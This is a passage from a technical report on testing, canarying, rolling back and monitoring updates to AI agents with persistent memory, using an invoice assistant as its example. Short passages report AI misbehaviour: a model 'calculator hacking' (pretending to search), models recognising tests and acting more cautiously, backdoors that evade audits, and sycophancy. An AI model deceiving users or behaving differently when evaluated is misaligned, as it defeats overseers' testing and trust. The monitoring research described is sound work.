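All these methods can start from a clean state, and many do. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues used harnesses without compaction and left compaction's effect on run-to-run variation to future work. To find late faults, a test has to start the new version with accumulated state.

The simplest way to test a new model is to let it use a copy of the live memory store. Goyal and Ray recommend this test and advise operators to treat a model upgrade as a "memory migration". But the test covers only how the new model reads old notes, not how it will rewrite them.

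A vendor could test the writing by replaying a past month. If the update is due on March 2, the vendor restores the store as it was on February 1 and gives February's mail, in order, to one copy of the assistant with the old model and another with the new one. It then tests both on the same invoices. The replay produces the nearest available substitute for the store a month after the update, and it might show that the new model shortens the Marlow note. AgingBench's paired runs use the same method with invented histories.

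One replay is a small sample, even if the vendor asks many questions at the end, because the answers aren't independent. If a single bad summary drops 20 facts, the 20 wrong answers that follow are one failure. The vendor needs to replay several stores, preferably from different customers, several times each.

OpenAI has replayed saved conversations on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each one off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They used these counts to forecast the model's behavior after release, and the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*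 (2026).

For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same predicted rates about as well overall as replay did. Replay was more accurate in eight of the eleven cases where rates changed substantially. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked.

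The method has a new model take over in the middle of a conversation, but it tests only one reply. It would miss a case where the new model leaves a rule out of a summary and then breaks that rule 50 messages later. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns, but they were estimating average rates of misbehavior in chats, not damage to an agent's memory.

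Replaying an agent's work is harder because the new model may call tools differently from the old one, and letting it act on live systems could do harm. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart.

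### Invented histories and idle sessions

A vendor without suitable records can generate artificial ones. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) simulates weeks to months of sessions in which facts appear, change and expire, along with casual conversations that should leave the memory unchanged. It records what the memory should contain before and after each session. *DynamicMem* (2026) covers 15 months, during which facts, habits and preferences change in different ways. *MemAudit* (2026) explains that simulated users let researchers set the hidden facts about a user in advance and control which ones the agent learns.

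Some faults, like the caching bug in idle Claude Code sessions, depend on elapsed time rather than the amount of history. To find them, a developer can list every time limit in the harness, such as a cache expiry or the deletion of notes after 90 days, and test just before and just after each one. The test should then continue for several turns, because the caching bug caused harm by repeating. A simulated clock makes a 90-day limit practical to test, but it cannot change the time on a provider's servers, so some tests require a real wait.

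The test also has to use the version customers will receive. Unrelated experiments hid the caching bug from Anthropic, which has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

A system prompt may contain dozens of instructions that engineers added for different reasons and different models. Testers can find out what each one does through *ablation*: they remove a single line, run the full set of tests, and put the line back before removing the next. Anthropic discovered through ablation that its length limit on replies was doing harm. The company now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations.

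Testing each line this way takes many runs because the differences are small. For a prompt of 60 lines, with 780 paired tasks per comparison, a tester needs 61 × 780, or about 48,000 runs. At the 5% level, about three of the 60 lines would appear to matter by chance. Guarding against these false alarms more than doubles the number of tasks and brings the total to over 100,000 runs. A vendor with a small budget could first test groups of lines, then split up any group that makes a difference.

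Removing lines one at a time can also miss the effects of lines in combination. If two lines state the same rule, removing either one changes nothing, although removing both would. Anthropic reports that its length limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes. A line that protects an instruction during compaction will also look useless if the ablation is run only on sessions too short to be compacted.

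### Whether artificial aging resembles real use

The obvious objection to these tests is that simulated users don't behave like real ones. *DolphinBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, acknowledges that its generated conversations may lack the variety of real ones and that its agents process the whole history before the first task. A real assistant learns while it works, so its mistakes can become part of its history.

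Models may also recognize an artificial history as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it flagged about 99% to 100% of conventional tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. If agents behave more cautiously when they recognize a test, an artificial history could make an update look safer than it is.

To measure how much accuracy OpenAI's forecasts lose with less suitable conversations, the same researchers repeated them with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But WildChat contains real conversations, so an invented history could do worse. Real records also go out of date. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño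 de la Rubia and Pafka found that the improved programs kept only a third of their gain on flights from the following year.

The objection is therefore strong against using artificial histories to predict how often a fault will occur or how many weeks it will take to appear, but weaker against using them to find faults. If a new model deletes a supplier's discount from an invented memory store and the old model keeps it, the vendor has found a real difference between the models, even if the supplier doesn't exist. A test that finds no difference is less reassuring, because the invented history may lack the condition that triggers the fault.

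### Privacy limits on real histories

Saved histories avoid some of these problems, but they contain private information. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through OpenAI's API. An invoice assistant would be excluded for several of these reasons, so a provider could replay a million conversations without including one like the wholesaler's.

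The vendor is better off if its customers let it keep copies. Chawla and Koul remove secrets and personal data as they record, before anything is stored, but keep the structure a test needs. Careless removal can still spoil a memory test. If every supplier's name becomes "[COMPANY]", the agent can no longer tell Marlow Steel's discount from anyone else's. Giving each supplier a consistent false name preserves the distinction, but if the original fault came from confusing two similar real names, the test may no longer reproduce it. The vendor could instead run the tests inside the wholesaler's own systems and take away only the scores, though its engineers would then need the bookkeeper's help to examine a failure.

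## Canary releases and soak periods, and what they cannot see

A vendor that cannot copy its customers' records can still test an update on their live traffic through a *canary release*. It applies the update to a small share of traffic, compares the results with the rest and decides whether to continue. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in one of Google's books on running reliable services, defines the practice as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, followed by an evaluation. Because the deployment is time-limited, the evaluation misses faults that appear later.

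### From a small share of traffic to a decision

Google gives the example of a web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. If the new version handles only 5% of traffic, the error rate for the whole service is 0.05 × 20% = 1%. This limits the harm but also makes the fault easy to miss, because 1% can look like ordinary noise. Engineers therefore count errors separately for the *canary*, the part of the service with the update, and the *control*, the part without it. Both have to run at the same time, because an operator who switches everyone over on Monday and compares the results with the weekend's will find differences that have nothing to do with the update.

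Google recommends using no more than about a dozen metrics that indicate problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow replies. A metric also shouldn't cover a longer period than the canary. In a 30-minute canary, a count of errors over the past hour includes errors from before the canary began. The decision rule sets how large a difference between the canary and the control is acceptable. If the canary does much worse, the release system pauses the rollout and restores the old version, or calls an engineer.

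If the new version's results are similar to the old version's, its share of traffic grows. Google's *Testing for Reliability* gives a rule of thumb of 0.1% of traffic on the first day, 1% on the second, 10% on the third and all of it on the fourth. For a changed prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours.

Google also requires a canary to last at least as long as one unit of work, which for a video service might be the encoding of one film. An invoice assistant posts an entry in a minute or so, but when it writes a note and relies on it later, the canary has to last from the writing of the note to its use. The wholesaler's new model shortened the Marlow note on March 9 and first acted on it on March 20. A four-day rollout that began on March 2 would have reached every customer by March 5.

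### A/B tests, shadow runs and feature flags

An *A/B test* also divides users between two versions, and Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". The two usually differ in purpose, since a canary checks whether an update does damage and an A/B test measures whether it is an improvement, often with half the users on each version. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each user stayed with one version throughout. The new support agent raised the share of questions resolved without human help by 9.0 percentage points.

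A *shadow run* sends a copy of live traffic to the new version and discards its replies, so it can continue for weeks without affecting anyone. Google warns that this works poorly for systems that keep state, because the two versions can influence each other, for example through a shared cache. An agent's shadow therefore needs its own copy of the memory store, and tools that only simulate payments. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests that a shadow run, or human approval of each action, may work better than a live canary for agents that change records.

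The invoice assistant is a good candidate for a shadow deployment, because most invoices arrive regardless of how it handled earlier ones. Over 21 days, the new model would maintain the shadow's memory store, and the vendor could compare the shadow's proposed payments with the real ones. But the shadow would read a ledger written by the live agent, so the vendor could not see how the new model's errors would spread through the ledger. The shadow would also roughly double the cost of running the model.

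AWS's *Implement change* explains that a *feature flag* lets an operator switch off a faulty feature without rolling back the whole release. Flags can also be used to run a canary. According to *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, Google's flag systems usually release a change to between 1% and 10% of users at first, and services that keep state assign it by user or by document. Changes to an agent with a memory need to be assigned the same way. If the vendor assigned each invoice at random, the old model would read notes that the new one had written, and damage from the canary would appear in the control group too.

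### "The canary passed, so the update is safe"

Spelled out, this argument runs:

1. The customers in the canary resemble the rest.
2. The metrics would reveal a serious fault.
3. The canary did no worse than the control group.
4. The conditions in the first few days resemble those that follow.
5. Therefore the update is safe for everyone.

The vendor can choose canary customers at random to support the premise that they represent the rest. The premise that good metrics indicate good behavior failed for GPT-4o in April 2025, when users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic version. A larger canary makes the measured difference from the control group more precise.

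Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* (2022) that gradual deployment assumes problems will become visible within the time people are willing to wait. Brooker finds this less obvious than the assumption that problems take some time to appear, and notes that subtle problems may take longer than that. In Google's 2025 cloud outage, for example, the condition that triggered the failure never occurred during the rollout. For an agent, later conditions also differ systematically from early ones, because its memory store keeps growing.

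### How many sessions a three-day canary exposes

Suppose a fault spoils 2% of sessions in which the agent's stored state is at least 21 days old, and no others. The vendor runs a three-day canary on 2,000 sessions. If they all start with an empty memory store, none can have state older than three days when the canary ends, so the fault cannot appear, however severe it is.

If the vendor uses existing sessions instead, and 5% have state that old, then 100 are exposed. The chance of at least one failure is

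1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The table compares several designs.

| Three-day canary | Sessions with state at least 21 days old | Chance of at least one failure | Sessions with 21 days of the new model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 new sessions | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 20,000 new sessions | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2,000 existing sessions, 5% old enough | 100 | 87% | 0 |
| 2,000 existing sessions, all old enough | 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 0 |

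The 100 exposed sessions produce two failures on average, which may be too few to notice. If 1% of all sessions go wrong for ordinary reasons, the canary will have about 20 other errors, give or take four, and two more will not stand out. Choosing only old sessions for the canary would raise the total to about 60 errors, which is hard to miss. The 87% is correct only if sessions fail independently. If the 100 sessions belong to ten customers, and the fault affects 2% of customers, the chance that it affects any of the ten is only 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

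The last column is zero in every row because on the third day the new model has written at most three days of notes, even in a store that is a year old. In AgingBench, the model swaps caused damage through what the new model wrote later.

### Why more traffic does not replace time

More traffic helps a canary detect sooner a fault that is rare but present from the start, such as misreading one invoice in 2,000, so Google advises that a service with more requests can run a shorter canary.

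LinkedIn used this kind of reasoning when it stopped a planned four-week A/B test after two weeks, because the effects were stable and the sample was large enough to detect them almost with certainty. The researchers had corrected for checking the results repeatedly, so the test was a sound way to measure the average effect, though poorly suited to finding a fault that begins in the third week. Stopping early carried little risk for LinkedIn's agent, because it keeps no memory of its own between sessions and users had only about 1.3 to 1.5 conversations each.

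Google's engineers classify faults by *order*. In a first-order fault, a request fails because the code is broken. In a second-order fault, one request damages data that a later request reads. If traffic to the new version grows exponentially, they can estimate the order U from the reports of failures:

U = R × K / C

In the formula U = RK/C, R is the current rate of reports, C is the number of reports so far, and K is the time traffic takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). If traffic grows tenfold a day, K is 10.4 hours. If 50 reports have come in and ten more arrive each hour, U = 10 × 10.4 / 50 ≈ 2, so the fault is probably second-order. A first-order fault with the same total would produce about five reports an hour.

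The shortened Marlow note is a second-order fault, but the estimate would not help the vendor. It works when later requests soon encounter the damaged data, and the Marlow note caused no failure for 11 days. Each customer also has a separate memory store, so damage in one store can only affect later sessions with the same customer. A customer with n sessions provides n(n − 1)/2 pairs in which the earlier session might damage a note and the later one might read it. For the same traffic of 2,000 sessions, 1,000 customers with two sessions each provide 1,000 pairs, while 100 customers with 20 sessions each provide 19,000, or 19 times as many chances for the fault to appear.

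Waiting does not help if nobody uses the system, as Brooker notes, because software faults mostly come from doing work. Counting requests is not enough either, because the mix of requests changes with the season. A vendor should therefore set a minimum for both time and requests, as Amazon's deployment guidance does for ordinary software. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes the guidance as requiring at least an hour after the first server and 12 hours after the first regional wave, plus a minimum amount of traffic, such as 100 requests of a particular kind. For an agent, it would be better to set the minimum as a number of sessions above a certain age.

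### What a soak period adds and costs

A *soak period* is a set time during which an update runs under observation before wider release. Google's engineers call this wait "baking the binary". It gives the new model time to fill a memory store with its own notes and to encounter monthly reports and rarely used suppliers.

A soak period should be long enough for the fault to develop and for the canary group to then supply enough exposed sessions. If the fault begins after 21 days and spoils 2% of sessions, the vendor needs 149 exposed sessions for a 95% chance of at least one failure. A canary group that supplies 20 such sessions a day would need about eight more days, so the soak would last about a month. The vendor doesn't know in advance when the fault will begin, but it can list the cycles it knows about, such as the month-end script or a rule that deletes notes after 90 days, and decide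 which ones the soak will cover.

During a month-long soak, the vendor has to support two versions, and the customers in the canary live with any fault for longer. Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once, because their effects can become mixed. Running one month-long soak at a time would allow about 12 updates a year, whereas LinkedIn typically revises its agent's prompts and retrieval settings every week. If a provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, the vendor can fit in two of these soaks at most.

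Long comparisons are also harder to interpret. Inputs can change while the comparison runs, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have given this problem little formal treatment. A simultaneous control group accounts for changes that affect both versions equally, but an update may perform worse on the new inputs, as the model that misread photos did. Checking for a significant difference every day for a month also produces more false alarms than checking once, unless the vendor uses a method designed for repeated checks.

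Lonkar recommends that an agent not change itself during a canary, since engineers would then be watching something other than what they had tested. But Lonkar counts persistent memory as part of the agent's configuration, so the rule, taken strictly, would prevent the changes that a soak is supposed to reveal. A workable version would freeze the weights, prompts and code but let the agent keep writing notes. Lonkar allows for a separately justified procedure when an agent does change during a canary, but does not provide one. Lonkar tested the statistical part of the proposal only in a simulation, with no real agent.

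### Keeping some customers on the old version

When a rollout reaches 100%, the control group disappears, and anyone who suspects a late fault can only compare behavior before and after the update, which is risky. The vendor can avoid this by keeping a random group of customers on the old version for several months. Both groups receive the same kinds of new invoices and build up memory for the same length of time, so a difference that first appears in the second month points to the update.

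Suppose the vendor has 400 customers and keeps 20 on the old version. By the sample-size formula for separate groups, the vendor needs about 2,300 invoices per version to tell a 2% error rate from a 1% rate. If each customer supplies 30 invoices a day, the 20 customers supply that many in four days, so the vendor could repeat the comparison every month. The vendor would actually need more invoices than the formula gives, because errors within one customer's store are related.

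The vendor can still send the group security fixes, but those customers miss the other improvements. The arrangement ends when the provider retires the old model.

A long-held reference also protects against many small losses. If the vendor compares each update only with the one before and accepts a loss of up to one point, ten updates can cost ten points without any of them failing the test. Lonkar therefore compares every update with a fixed reference version. When the reference itself becomes outdated, the new reference must pass a *bridge test* against the old one. If ε is the loss allowed relative to the current reference, and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the losses allowed at each change of reference, the total loss since the original is at most

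ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …

The limit is five points, with two allowed for an update and one for each of three changes of reference. The guarantee is statistical and applies only while the measure and the mix of tasks stay the same. It covers only performance on test tasks, which would not reveal a fault that needs a month of stored notes unless they include such notes.

### Rollback and the notes left behind

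If the vendor reinstalls the old model on April 17, the Marlow note will still read "offers discount". The old model will follow it and pay the next invoice in full. Rolling back restores W in the formula for behavior, but leaves M(t) as the new model wrote it. Brooker makes the same point about all software that keeps state.

Ordinary software often fails visibly in this situation. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that compresses the data it saves, which the old version then can't read. AWS prevents this by splitting the change into two releases. The first lets every server read the new format while all of them still write the old one. After a bake period of usually a few days, the second starts writing the new format. AWS also rehearses the sequence in a test environment by updating half the servers, then the rest, then rolling all of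 them back.

Notes in plain English never cause a reading error, so the old model would accept the damaged note. But a vendor could borrow the two steps by first letting the new model handle invoices while the old model continues to write the notes, then handing over the writing later. If the vendor rolled back during the first step, it would have no notes by the new model to clean up, though the new model's mistakes could still reach the memory through the work that the old model records. The vendor would also have to pay for both models.

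A *snapshot* is a complete copy of the memory store at one moment. *ChronoMem* saves one at every write. It contrasts this with Google's Vertex AI service, which keeps past versions of each entry separately, and with tools that rewind a single session but leave longer-lived memory unchanged. Restoring a snapshot removes the good notes made since then along with the bad ones.

Version labels allow a more selective repair. AWS stores the version of the format with the data, and the same idea works for notes. The store would label each note with the date and the versions of the model and harness that wrote it, and would keep the earlier text of any note that was rewritten. Suppose that by April 17 the new model has added 60 notes and rewritten 12. The vendor could use the labels to find these notes, restore the earlier text of the 12, and have someone review the 60.

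Even then, the damage may have spread. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, point out that deleting a faulty memory leaves in place the conclusions, actions and further memories that came from it. Their method records which memories each step used and traces what depended on the faulty one. It keeps anything with independent support and reruns only the steps needed for a corrected answer. In 150 test cases it recovered the right answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, which had a language model judge what to repair. However, when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. The method also assumes that someone has already identified the faulty memory and that the agent kept detailed records.

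No repair of memory brings back money already sent. The wholesaler would have to ask Marlow for a credit and correct the ledger.

Few research systems support any of this. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works related to persistent agents and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. LinkedIn avoids most of the problem by storing long-term knowledge only in versioned files that engineers have evaluated, so it can restore an earlier version of everything at once. But an agent built this way would not remember the bookkeeper's remark about Marlow. Stored data can also still slow recovery. When a search index became polluted, rebuilding it took hours, so LinkedIn sent queries to a set of content known to be safe and recovered within minutes.

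### How AI companies stage releases

In May 2025, OpenAI said it tested ChatGPT updates with prepared evaluations, expert testing and safety tests, followed by a small A/B test. It said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. This would bring in more opinions, but it would help catch late faults only if volunteers used the new model for weeks with their existing ChatGPT memories.

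Anthropic promised in April 2026 to add soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could make Claude Code less intelligent. It did not say how long the soaks would last or whether they would include old sessions. A one-hour soak would have been long enough for the caching bug to begin in an idle session, but not for a note to fade over several weeks.

LinkedIn tries new methods in new, low-traffic workflows before extending them to established ones. This limits how many people a mistake can affect, and it suits an agent without long-term memory. For an agent like the invoice assistant, new workflows would be the worst place to look for late faults, because they have the least accumulated state.

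### When waiting does more harm

Every day of a soak also delays the benefits of the update for the customers who are waiting. Let b be the daily benefit per customer, S the length of the soak in days, p the chance of a late fault that the soak would catch, h the fault's daily cost per customer, and T the number of days it would otherwise continue. The soak is worthwhile if

p × h × T > b × S

Suppose the update saves each customer $5 a day, a late fault would cost $100 a day, and both S and T are 28 days. The soak then pays for itself if p, the chance of such a fault, is above 5%. If the update fixes a problem that costs each customer $50 a day, p would have to be above 50% to justify the soak, and the vendor should release the update quickly. Nobody has measured p for real agents, so the formula mainly helps a vendor see which assumption its decision depends on.

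Security fixes have the clearest need for speed because, as Brooker points out, attackers may learn of a flaw at the same time as the vendor. Lonkar suggests setting the canary's length according to the risk of the change, before seeing any results, so that nobody shortens it because the early numbers look good. Brooker also recommends separating code that alters important stored data from code that needs to change often. For the invoice assistant, a fix to the mailbox connection could then go out the same day, while a new model for writing notes waited a month.

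## Monitoring a running system and tracing a change to its cause

The agent keeps writing notes after even a month-long soak test ends, so the vendor can catch later faults only by monitoring the live system. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes reducing a complicated deployment to a series of numbers, one for each period, and testing the series for a change. The vendor's choice of what to measure determines which faults it can find.

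### Signals and their blind spots

| Signal | Strength | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed daily probes (the same test questions every day) | The input stays constant, so a changed answer points to the system | Anything the questions don't cover, and all memory faults if the probes go to a fresh agent |
| Sampled outputs judged by a model | Covers real work | Errors that look correct without the missing fact |
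| Tool-call and retry rates | Cheap, because the harness already records them | Wrong actions that run smoothly |
| User reports | Can reveal problems nobody thought to measure | Errors that users don't see or don't report |
| Retention (whether customers keep using the product) | Reflects what matters to customers | Faults too small or too recent to drive anyone away |

Most of these checks would have missed the shortened Marlow note. The assistant paid the wrong amount on the March 20 invoice, but it used the same tools in the same order as it would have for the right amount. A judge that saw only the invoice and the payment would have approved it, and the bookkeeper didn't notice the error for 21 days. Comparing each payment with the last few to the same supplier would have flagged it that day, but someone would have had to think of that check in advance.

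If the vendor sends probes to a live assistant that has a memory, the questions and answers may end up in its notes. It is safer to copy the memory store each day, run the probes on the copy and then discard it. Broad probes can also get expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

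A judge requires a model call for every output it checks, so *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses one only after an alarm that takes less compute has fired. These alarms learn an agent's normal activity from healthy runs, then add up the departures from it. OpenAI's engineers combined several signals in the Codex investigation, modeling retention and tracing users' feedback to particular machines.

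### The cumulative-sum alarm

Suppose 4% of the assistant's payments normally need correcting, and a late fault raises the rate to 6%. One week at 6% proves little, because ordinary weeks vary by more than that. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Here x(t) is the failure rate in week t, μ is the normal rate, and k is an allowance for variation the vendor is willing to ignore. The sum S starts at zero and cannot go below it. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

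With μ = 4%, k = 1 point and h = 5 points, each week at 6% adds 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 point, so the sum is 5 after five weeks and 6 after six. Under the rule given by JMP, a maker of statistical software, the alarm comes when the sum exceeds h, which happens in week six. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a rule that stops as soon as the sum reaches h, which would put the alarm in week five.

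Real rates fluctuate, but at 150 invoices a week the alarm would still take five to six weeks on average to detect the fault, with one false alarm roughly every three years. A simpler rule, triggered by any single week above 8%, would raise false alarms about as often but take eight or nine weeks to detect the same fault. A vendor that monitors ten independent measures this way should expect about three false alarms a year.

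The last week in which the sum stood at zero is a natural estimate of when the fault began, so an engineer can start searching the ledger there. JMP describes a variant that starts the sum partway to the threshold, to react faster to a fault present at the start. Starting at 2.5 would move the alarm in this example to week three. The head start helps with faults that begin on the day of an update, but it will have faded by the time a late fault begins.

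### Why repeated checking raises false alarms

A single significance test at the 5% level has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the vendor runs a fresh test every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on streams of 1,200 scored answers in which nothing had changed. A rolling test, repeated at each new check, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

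*Sequential tests* allow someone to look at the data as often as they like. Many now work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a bettor starts with $1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each wrong payment, and multiplies it by 0.94/0.96 ≈ 0.979 after each correct one. If the error rate is still 4%, the average multiplier is

0.04 × 1.5 + 0.96 × 0.979 = 1

so the bettor cannot expect to gain. The chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. If the rate has risen to 6%, it reaches $20 after about 700 invoices on average, or nearly five weeks.

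A single bet that begins on the release date is slow to detect a late fault. After 20 uneventful weeks, a $1 stake has typically shrunk to less than a thousandth of a cent, and once the fault begins, it takes about 18 weeks just to get back to $1. The remedy is to start a new $1 bet at every invoice and track the combined total. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this changes the guarantee to one about the average time before a false alarm. With the alarm set at a total of $7,800, that average would be at least 7,800 invoices, or a year's work. The cumulative sum avoids the same problem by never falling below zero.

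### Tests for changes in behavior

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to a model's answers. They give the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier answers how the two sets of scores differ and bets on the next pair. If b is the original model's score and b′ the current model's, the bettor's wealth W changes by the rule

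W(t) = W(t−1) × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The tolerance ε allows for differences too small to matter, because dividing by e^ε makes the bet lose money unless the difference is large enough. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the test reports a change when W reaches 20.

Richter and colleagues weakened the safety training of three open-weight models to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3, and it gave false alarms less than 5% of the time when nothing had changed. When a better translation model replaced Llama 3, the test detected the switch within 100 answers in nearly every run. But it needs a program that can score the behavior in question. The researchers also warn that it can miss narrow changes, such as a backdoor that only certain inputs activate, so it might also miss the effect of a single supplier's damaged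 note.

The test also requires the old model to keep running. Zhou and colleagues' monitor needs only a sample of outputs from before the change, and 30 were enough in their experiments. It updates its hypothesis about what has changed as new outputs arrive. In one version, a language model reads the outputs and proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The monitor then tests the hypothesis on the next output, so it cannot use the same data both to choose a question and to test it.

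A test at the University of California, San Francisco, compared adaptive monitors with monitors that used a fixed measure, using notes that an AI scribe had drafted for rheumatologists before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update much sooner. They also showed that the new drafts were shorter and that doctors had to restructure them less often. Many of the doctors considered the update an improvement, so an alarm means only that something has changed.

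The guarantee assumes observations are independent, but one bad note can cause errors in many payments. A vendor can reduce the problem by counting each customer once a week instead of counting every payment.

### When the judge changes

A model that judges outputs can also change. If the provider updates it, scores may fall even though the agent works as well as before. Li's remedy is to have the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of *anchors*, old answers that people have already scored. Since the anchors don't change, a new gap between the judge's scores and the human ones can only come from the judge.

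Li tested this method on 60 streams from each of two datasets, with 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five new answers. When the judge moved from one Gemini model to a newer, more lenient one, the method detected the change in all 60 streams on one dataset and 50 on the other. With 50 anchors and one check per 20 answers, it detected the change in only 7% of streams. When the judge was given a stricter scoring prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams on the first dataset and all 120 on the second.

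The system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. It typically took around 500 answers to detect the more lenient judge. At 30 invoices a day, the wholesaler's vendor would wait more than three weeks. Pooling answers from all the vendor's customers would shorten the wait, because they share one judge.

### Detecting a provider's silent changes

The vendor can log its own releases, but it cannot see what its model provider changes. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly check of first-token probabilities is one way to detect those changes from outside. To test it, they made 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. The table below gives each method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Costs are for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

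| Method | What the provider must return | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Border inputs | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* and covers a slightly different set of models, so it is only roughly comparable to the other rows. It matters because only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned probabilities.

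A *border input* is a prompt for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first output token. At temperature 0, a model starts its response to most prompts with the same token every time, but on a border input, tiny fluctuations in the arithmetic make it alternate between the two. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. If an unchanged model picks each token half the time, three samples from one border input will agree by chance 25% of the time. The chance that this happens for all five prompts in a set is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000.

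In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, this method found eight lasting changes. Together AI, the provider involved in one of them, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model. In a separate survey, the search for border inputs failed on about a fifth of the endpoints.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with an authentic copy of the model that the auditor runs. The test's queries look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognize them and use the proper model only for those. The vendor can run this test only for a model whose weights it can obtain.

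All these methods can detect that a service has changed, but not whether the change matters to the wholesaler. They are also poor at detecting faults that affect few requests. If a routing error sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, as one did at Anthropic in August 2025, an hourly probe will reach one of those servers about once every five days. A probe of the model alone also contains none of the assistant's notes, so a clean result does not rule out the memory, the harness or the tools as the cause.

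### What to record

After an alarm, an engineer has to find out which part of the system was responsible. The formula for behavior shows what the log needs. For each action, it should contain:

- the exact model ID and any information the provider gives about its servers
- the versions of the harness, prompts, settings and feature flags
- the notes the search returned, with the date and model that wrote each one
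- the tools' versions and their actual replies

The log also has to cover maintenance work, because the most important event in the Marlow case was the tidying session on March 9, when the assistant made no payments.

Asking a language model to find what went wrong from such a log is unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best judges identify the responsible step only about 14% of the time on a standard benchmark. The step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the decision was made, and a transcript shows what happened around a failure but not what would have happened otherwise.

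### Replaying a failure with one thing changed

The alternative is to run the failed case again with one component changed. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends keeping everything before the decision fixed, because a complete rerun may diverge for unrelated reasons. For the March 20 invoice, the vendor might get these results:

| Replay | Payment | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Full price | The failure can be reproduced |
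| Old model, same store | Full price | The way the new model reads notes is not to blame |
| New model, store from March 8 | 2% off | Something written since March 8 matters |
| New model, March 20 store, original Marlow entry | 2% off | That entry is enough to explain the error |

The vendor now knows which note caused the error, but not why the note was short. The log shows that the new model rewrote it on March 9, so the vendor replays that tidying session ten times with each model. If the new model drops the terms in eight runs and the old one in none, the update caused the fault.

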